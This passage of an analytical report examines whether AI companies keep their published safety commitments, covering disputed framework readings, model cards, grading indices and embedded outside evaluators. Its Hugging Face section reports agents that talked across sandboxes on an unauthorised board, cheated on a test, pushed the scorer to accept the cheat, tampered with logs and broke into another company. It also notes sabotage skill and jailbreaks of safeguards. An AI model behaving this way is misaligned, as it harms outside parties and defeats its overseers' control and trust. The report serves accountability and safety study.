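Google and OpenAI have since become more punctual. Google dated its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) 1 August, the day the model came out, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same month for the card and the release. In 2026 OpenAI published long system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, with results from outside testers. Google's February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only nine pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for much of the detail. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, calls the card "way better than nothing" but considers quick summaries unacceptable for such a capable model.

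### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model had passed the warning scores on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks and OpenAI could not therefore rule out that it had reached the High threshold.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings three requirements: protection against theft of the weights, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The dispute concerns the third, and whether it also depends on "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI mentions autonomy in some of the relevant passages but not in the requirement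 itself:

| Part of the framework | OpenAI's wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass controls might undermine OpenAI's oversight | OpenAI's |
| Required safeguards | Protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | If a model is High in any tracked area, require a misalignment safeguards report | The critics', though OpenAI lists this as a "potential response" |
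| Arguments that a safeguards report may use | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The critics' |

OpenAI used the model internally without meeting that standard. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its monitoring of internal use ran after the fact, so it could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. In a note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

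The Midas Project compared the card with the framework and accused OpenAI of breaking both its own rules and California's AI law, SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests or in the judgement of OpenAI's own experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

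OpenAI's reading is possible, since safeguards are meant to reduce a particular risk, and OpenAI had described this risk as arising only with autonomy. But the critics' reading fits the text better. The strongest evidence for it is the last row of the table, because if a lack of autonomy is an argument a company can make in a safeguards report, it can't also be a reason to skip the report. An outside reviewer had also read the text this way in April 2025, long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording unambiguous, according to Gallagher.

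OpenAI also had time to clarify the text, because in November 2025 it already expected its models to reach the High threshold soon (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*).

Even on OpenAI's own reading, the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company, reported that the model solved none of its challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. CAISI, the US testing centre, saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models, and warned that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

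OpenAI's own card shows that the company rated the model High and did not have misalignment safeguards of the required standard for internal use. Whether the framework required them is still disputed, though the critics have the stronger case. Nobody has shown that the omission caused harm. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model rarely tried to misbehave, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI also kept the part of the promise that concerned customers. It added monitoring and identity checks, and disclosed that red-teamers had found six universal jailbreaks of one safeguard.

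### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promises a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That version of the framework was in force until 17 April 2026, according to the dated list on Google DeepMind's website.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, its slow, careful reasoning mode. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called it "a major upgrade". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new safety results with it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked publicly whether there was a system card. When the Midas Project asked Google directly, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations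 applied. Google later said that it had also run further tests, and that these confirmed the upgrade was safe to launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation of the new model, mostly in Deep Think mode. Mowshowitz concludes that the upgrade had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and Gallagher considers this likely. If they are right, Google's first answer was wrong, and for a week the public had access to a new frontier model while Google cited the evaluation of an older one.

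The card's results show why a new assessment mattered. The model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and a human reference score of 1. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could pass consistently. Google found that the model had not reached any critical capability level.

Google published late, but no breach has been established. It promised to carry out an assessment, and the clause sets no date for publishing it. The card is dated only "February 2026", so outsiders can't tell whether Google finished the assessment before 12 February.

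### A disputed "Critical" rating, and Anthropic's second framework

OpenAI's promise to halt work on any Critical model came into question in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Calvin said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria for Critical, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed.

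OpenAI's later statements suggest that it did not. In August it named a different model, Astra, as possibly Critical, and said that Astra had taken no part in the break-in. The attack certainly happened, but it is uncertain whether it warranted a Critical rating, because a single break-in cannot show that a model could do the same to many hardened systems. Whether this was a new kind of attack on a hardened target is for OpenAI to judge under its own framework. OpenAI did take some of the measures that a Critical rating would have required. It says that immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

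The Midas Project's record includes Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, defended the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". The Midas Project compared documents that Anthropic itself had published.

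Anthropic confirms the change in its own policy. It changed the rule openly and does not appear to have been required to pause under the old one, so the change was not a breach. But the separate framework meant that Anthropic's most detailed promises were never among those the law would enforce.

### Promises kept

In May 2025 Anthropic kept a promise even though doing so was somewhat inconvenient and probably lost it some sales. Its policy required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them when it released Claude Opus 4, adding classifiers to block weapons questions and tighter controls against theft of the weights. It announced this itself, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not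 established this.

Outsiders can confirm that the classifiers exist by using the product, but they have to take Anthropic's word for most of the security measures. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard that month. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but Anthropic still chose the stricter option for Opus 4 when the evidence was uncertain.

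OpenAI's best example of keeping a promise is its partial halt of work on Astra in August 2026. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, while others continued under the new rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. OpenAI at least partly kept its promise to halt, but the public evidence for the pause comes from the company itself.

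Two examples from Google DeepMind involve promises to carry out an activity, the easiest kind to keep. The company promised to look more closely at any model that reached an "alert threshold", a warning score set below each critical level. Because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold for cyberattacks, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further, with and without Deep Think, and reported that it was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. The only public source for this is Google's model card, which gives a summary without the underlying results. The company had also held back the first Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025 while it finished safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

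### How possible breaches come to light

Twelve of these fifteen cases involve a possible breach or a withdrawn promise. Insiders or reporters' enquiries revealed four of the twelve. Outsiders found six by comparing public documents or noticing that a document was missing, and the company itself disclosed the central facts in the other two. In the remaining three cases the company kept its promise, and this became known through its own announcements.

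The four cases from insiders and reporters date from 2022 to 2024, and the six found through documents date from 2025 and 2026. One likely reason is that companies now publish more frameworks and system cards, so watchdogs have more to compare. This doesn't show that companies now hide less, because only certain kinds of breach can be found in documents. Anyone can see when a framework is late, for example, but only people inside OpenAI knew how much computing power the Superalignment team had asked for. Evaluators with the employee-level access that OpenAI pledged in September 2026 could check promises that can't be checked from public documents.

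Some problems also reach the public only because a company chooses to reveal them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model built to work for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access to the model, written new tests and improved the safeguards before letting staff use it again. It also revealed the Hugging Face break-in, although California's disclosure rules did not require it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face might have disclosed the break-in anyway.

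The Midas Project's case about GPT-5.3-Codex likewise relied on OpenAI's own description of the weakness in its monitoring. Because the evidence depends so much on what companies choose to disclose, nobody can calculate a compliance rate from a list like this one.

Nobody knows what share of broken promises the public learns about. As an illustration, suppose it learns of 90% of those about documents but only 10% of those about internal conduct. If all ten cases that outsiders, insiders and reporters brought to light were real breaches, the six about documents would represent about seven breaches in total, and the four about internal conduct would represent 40.

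The number of promises kept is just as uncertain, because companies rarely make the news for following their rules. Vague promises also distort the count. They are nearly impossible to break, so a company could improve its apparent record by promising less. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told Transformer in 2024 that a programme rewarding people for reporting flaws could exclude many problems with the models themselves and still arguably satisfy the White House commitments.

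| Case | How it came to light | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Bing test in India, 2022 | Former employee | Broken; Microsoft confirmed it |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power, 2023 | Insiders | Probably broken; OpenAI gave no figures |
| Several companies: early access for the UK institute, 2023 | Reporters | Mostly unmet by April 2024; wording too loose to prove a breach |
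| OpenAI: testing of GPT-4o, 2024 | Whistleblower | Hurried; no minimum time to break |
| xAI: date for its framework, 2025 | Watchdog | Broken |
| xAI: honesty limit, 2025 | Watchdog | Broken, unless coding models were exempt |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Reporters noticed it was missing | 22 days late |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 system card, 2025 | Reporters noticed it was missing | Never published; probably not required |
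| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | Watchdog reading the system card | Safeguards missing; the text favours the critics |
| Google: Gemini 3 Deep Think assessment, 2026 | Outsiders noticed it was missing | Published late; a breach is unproven |
| OpenAI: halt after the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Company disclosure | Attack certain; Critical rating disputed |
| Anthropic: promise to pause, 2026 | Company disclosure | Withdrawn openly |
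| Anthropic: safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Company announcement | Kept |
| OpenAI: halt for Astra, 2026 | Company announcement | Kept at least in part |
| Google DeepMind: extra hacking tests, 2026 | Company's model card | Kept, on Google's account |

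## Grading companies from what they publish

Individual cases can't show which companies are more careful, because outsiders examine some companies much more closely than others. Researchers have tried to correct for this by asking the same questions about every company and adding up the answers. Four such projects cover the leading AI companies, all relying mainly on what the companies publish.

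### Turning a promise into points

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments don't specify what a company must do to fulfil them, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the commitments' wording. A company gets a point for each indicator if its own public documents contain enough evidence for a yes.

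In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. OpenAI's marks were:

| Does the company... | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|
| empower its trust and safety teams? | 0 |
| advance AI safety research? | 1 |
| take steps to advance privacy? | 1 |
| take steps to protect children? | 1 |

OpenAI therefore scored 3 out of 4, or 75%, on this commitment. To earn the missing point, it needed to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI missed four other indicators, on detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses and helping citizens understand AI. Overall, it scored 25 out of 30, or 83%, the highest of the 16 companies.

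Small questions still require some judgement, though less than large ones. Nobody has defined how much research counts as advancing AI safety, so Wang and colleagues gave points for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company also did things that had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers marked every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. The two researchers disagreed on an average of about seven marks per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means little.

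The total also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and red-teaming has three, so publishing test results can earn a company more than twice as many points as doing the tests. Another four indicators concern ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the companies make no models that produce either, but all eight got the four points. A company with 11 points, including these four, scores 37%. Without the four indicators, it would have 7 out of 26, or 27%.

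### How the signatories scored

Anthropic came second with 80%, followed by Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results section, but the 16 scores listed there average 52.5%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI companies, averaged 74%, and the other ten signatories averaged 41%. The scores are based on evidence up to 31 December 2024.

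On red-teaming, the researchers asked whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for coverage. The other 14 companies may have tested for all those risks, but they didn't publish enough to show it.

The scores are much less informative about interpretability and staged release. Interpretability falls under the single indicator for AI safety research, so a company with a large interpretability programme gets the same point as one with a modest safety project of another kind. No indicator covers staged release.

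Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two out of three points, and Amazon and Google got one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that doesn't match the individual scores. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme for detecting insider threats.

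A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights. Some of the 11 largely don't develop models, and others may have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

### What the safety frameworks promise about outside checks

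Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, examined how much companies had promised. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit.

They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important and calculated an average for each of four areas, which count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, so its overall score was:

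(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

This was the highest score among the 12 companies. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing anything new.

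Marks for outside verification were particularly poor:

| What the company promises | Highest mark | Companies with that mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will verify its protection against theft of the weights | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Outsiders will verify its safeguards against misuse | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| It will not interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | None above zero |

Anthropic described planned security audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required independent security audits for models rated High, but gave no details for Critical ones. OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, described outside checks of their misuse safeguards as optional. Every company scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could occur.

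System cards show that these companies do use outside testers. But Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, and a company that hires testers without promising to do so can stop at any time. Anthropic's marks are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### A panel's letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than either study. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, up to 3 June. Besides company documents, it used news reports, safety benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy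 group Encode. The institute's home page still linked to this edition on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F |
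| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- | D- |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- overall. Anthropic's average of 2.66 was only 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+.

Anthropic led because of its technical research, governance, openness and relatively detailed framework. The reviewers criticised it for weakening its promise to pause and for some of its military work. They considered OpenAI's risk assessment the strongest, with a broad range of tests and outside testers, but objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind lost marks because it is unclear who can stop a release independently of the company's executives.

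xAI failed partly because of what its product had done. The reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. One reviewer also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which included no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework and did poorly on safety benchmarks, and Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

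Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why the framework Mistral promised in Seoul is missing.

The index also covers interpretability and red-teaming. The reviewers gave the leading companies credit for their technical research, but one argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy, partly because it does not account for how people use a model. The institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some outside testers were less independent because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid them.

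### Why the rankings differ

The fourth project measures how open companies are. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The indicators cover a model's training data, computing power, energy use, safety tests, customers and effects on society, so only some concern safety.

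IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Stricter marking may explain part of this fall, since the researchers changed the indicators and required more useful information for several of them. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project.

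The table compares the four projects:

| Company | 2023 commitments (16 companies) | Safety frameworks (12) | AI Safety Index (9) | Transparency Index (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2nd, 80% | 1st, 34% | 1st, C+ | 4th |
| OpenAI | 1st, 83% | 2nd, 33% | 2nd, C | 7th |
| Google | 3rd, 77% | 5th, 20% | 3rd, C | 5th |
| Meta | Joint 5th, 67% | 4th, 21% | 4th, D+ | 9th |
| xAI | Did not sign | Joint 8th, 16% | 7th, F | Joint last, 14 points |
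| IBM | 7th, 53% | Not graded | Not graded | 1st, 95 points |

IBM's results show most clearly that the projects measure different things. IBM discloses more than any other company about how it builds and sells its models, but its documents supported only 16 of the 30 indicators drawn from its promises to the White House. A customer who wants to know where a model's training data came from will find the Transparency Index more useful, while someone worried about biological weapons will learn more from the other three projects.

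Meta's framework scored less than one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind's, so a few different judgements could have reversed their order. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described specific ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta did worse than Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index, for which the institute's reviewers also considered research, tests and harm to users, where Meta's record was weaker.

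OpenAI ranked first on the 2023 commitments but seventh on transparency. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, plus others that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions covered rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems and how long a company keeps users' data. The studies also cover different periods, and OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

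All three projects that focus on safety rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent rankings would be, because the projects share sources and people. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the study of the 2023 commitments and the Transparency Index.

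### Do high scores mean good conduct?

The main objection to these projects is that they grade documents more than behaviour. Stelling and colleagues give a lower mark to a company that honestly writes that it may pause development than to one that writes that it will pause and later doesn't. They acknowledge that their method can underrate a company with strong practices but sparse documents, and overrate one with detailed promises but poor follow-through.

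Some of the results support the objection. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, partly because it had published the industry's most detailed account of how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. Yet in the summer of 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and then a coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonesty. xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in the draft of its framework, and Grok 4's hacking results exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing Grok 4.

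OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming and the point for safety research, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. That year it reportedly rushed the testing of GPT-4o, and it dissolved its Superalignment team. Neither could lower its score, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks. They did this partly for fairness, so that every company controls its own score through what it publishes. But it also means a company can't lose points for conduct it doesn't disclose.

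It also helps a company to know what the graders want. SaferAI contributed to the writing of G42's framework, then ranked it third of the 12, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI disclosed its role and published its reasons for all 780 marks, so readers can check whether it was too generous. In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports and worked closely with the researchers scored considerably higher.

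The evidence that candour lowers a company's grades is more mixed. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to internal use, and it admitted that they had finished late. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate such risks earlier, but it gave no such advice to companies that had disclosed nothing. OpenAI still shared the highest grade for risk assessment, and the reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. Anthropic's new policy may be a better test once somebody grades it by SaferAI's method, because Anthropic openly acknowledges in it what the company can't promise to do alone, and that would probably lower its marks.

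Wang and colleagues defend grading companies on what they publish by arguing that the commitments were public and meant to earn public trust, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They concede that companies explicitly promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. OpenAI scored 5 out of 7 (71%) on that one and 20 out of 23 (87%) on the others. Its failure to report its model's limitations adequately is a shortcoming whatever it does in private, but it might have lost its point for insider threats only because it kept its safeguards secret.

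The reply is stronger for safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies publish them so that outsiders can hold them to account, and a practice that a company leaves out can't serve that purpose. A low mark is then a fair criticism of the framework, even if the company is more careful than it appears. But a high mark isn't good evidence of conduct, since the company may not do what it wrote.

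The Future of Life Institute partly avoids the problem by considering lawsuits, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. But its grades are harder to check, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. The institute also can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

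Companies could make grading more reliable by matching each commitment to evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and what they would have done anyway. The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done on each, although the page doesn't prove that those actions were enough.

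Outsiders can also test some promises without relying on a company's documents. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions and found that two withstood the attacks, while the other two each cost less than $300 to break.

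## Independent evaluators inside the companies

Someone who grades a company from its published documents can't see what the company left out. Since 2025 some AI companies have let outside evaluators read internal records, question staff and, most recently, work in company offices. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. The company usually keeps a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's public report under their contract, so the public may learn what the evaluator concluded but not why.

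### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began in October 2025 by reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic supplied existing internal documents without redactions, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this non-public evidence. It also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic's account.

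In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators who have to finish before a release don't have that evidence.

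METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

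METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An ordinary reader could have questioned the survey's design but would have struggled to find the miscount.

METR published one review of the original report and another of a version that Anthropic planned to revise, and told readers to rely on the first review. A company therefore can't make the criticism disappear by correcting the text. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the survey and other internal evidence out of the public report.

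Anthropic could also veto METR's review of the misalignment section of its August risk report, or remove any part of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October 2026. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews.

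### One exercise at four companies

Reviews like these start from a document the company wrote, so the company chooses the questions. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of a single model, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that, between 16 February and 16 March, AI agents used inside these companies would start operating outside their developers' control. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

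With that statement, readers who can't see what is missing at least know whether it matters. But the exercise was a voluntary pilot, and xAI did not take part. It also covered only one month, so its findings go out of date quickly when companies release new models every few weeks. The industry's most serious known incident happened less than four months after the period covered.

### The Hugging Face incident

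In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes but had found a way to exchange messages on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days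 trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so more to learn how OpenAI scored the test than to steal the answers. That is less sinister than a plan to escape, but a model that attacks another company to get a better score is still dangerous.

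As Apollo Research has argued, tests of a finished model shortly before its release come too late to prevent an incident like this. METR had made the general argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Somebody sending prompts to one copy of a model would also probably not recreate the agents' cooperation, which took place over several days through a shared channel.

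Tests of the final model can't reveal the cause either. Two weeks after the attack, METR set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident should establish. According to The Decoder, this included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. Answering these questions requires training records. Six days at OpenAI were enough to describe how the agents behaved and reasoned, but METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

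The investigators were fairly free to show their evidence. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They published an appendix on their methods, but not their prompts or code.

### The pledges of September 2026, and the agreements

In a September essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed, among other things, that every frontier company let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wrote that Anthropic was committing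 to this step alone. The same month, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems.

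| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge in September | Ongoing, employee-like access | Employee-level access |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools, at nearly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Whatever falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Audience | The public, through METR's risk assessments | The public, through the assessors' own publications |
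| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic kept the main part of its pledge, employee-like access for evaluators, within about a month by giving six people almost the same access as its own risk team. But the pledge covered more than access. Amodei also wanted evaluators to check commitments and report incidents, while Anthropic's announcement describes METR's public work as risk assessments, which are different from checking whether a company did what it promised.

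OpenAI's agreements match its pledge less closely. An assessor with an agreed scope may need permission to follow something odd into another team's work, which an employee can often do without asking. OpenAI's power to request a delay could matter most just before a release, when bad news is most useful to outsiders. But four organisations have a wider range of skills than one. Goodfire, for example, could in principle repeat the kind of white-box measurement that nobody outside a company can normally check.

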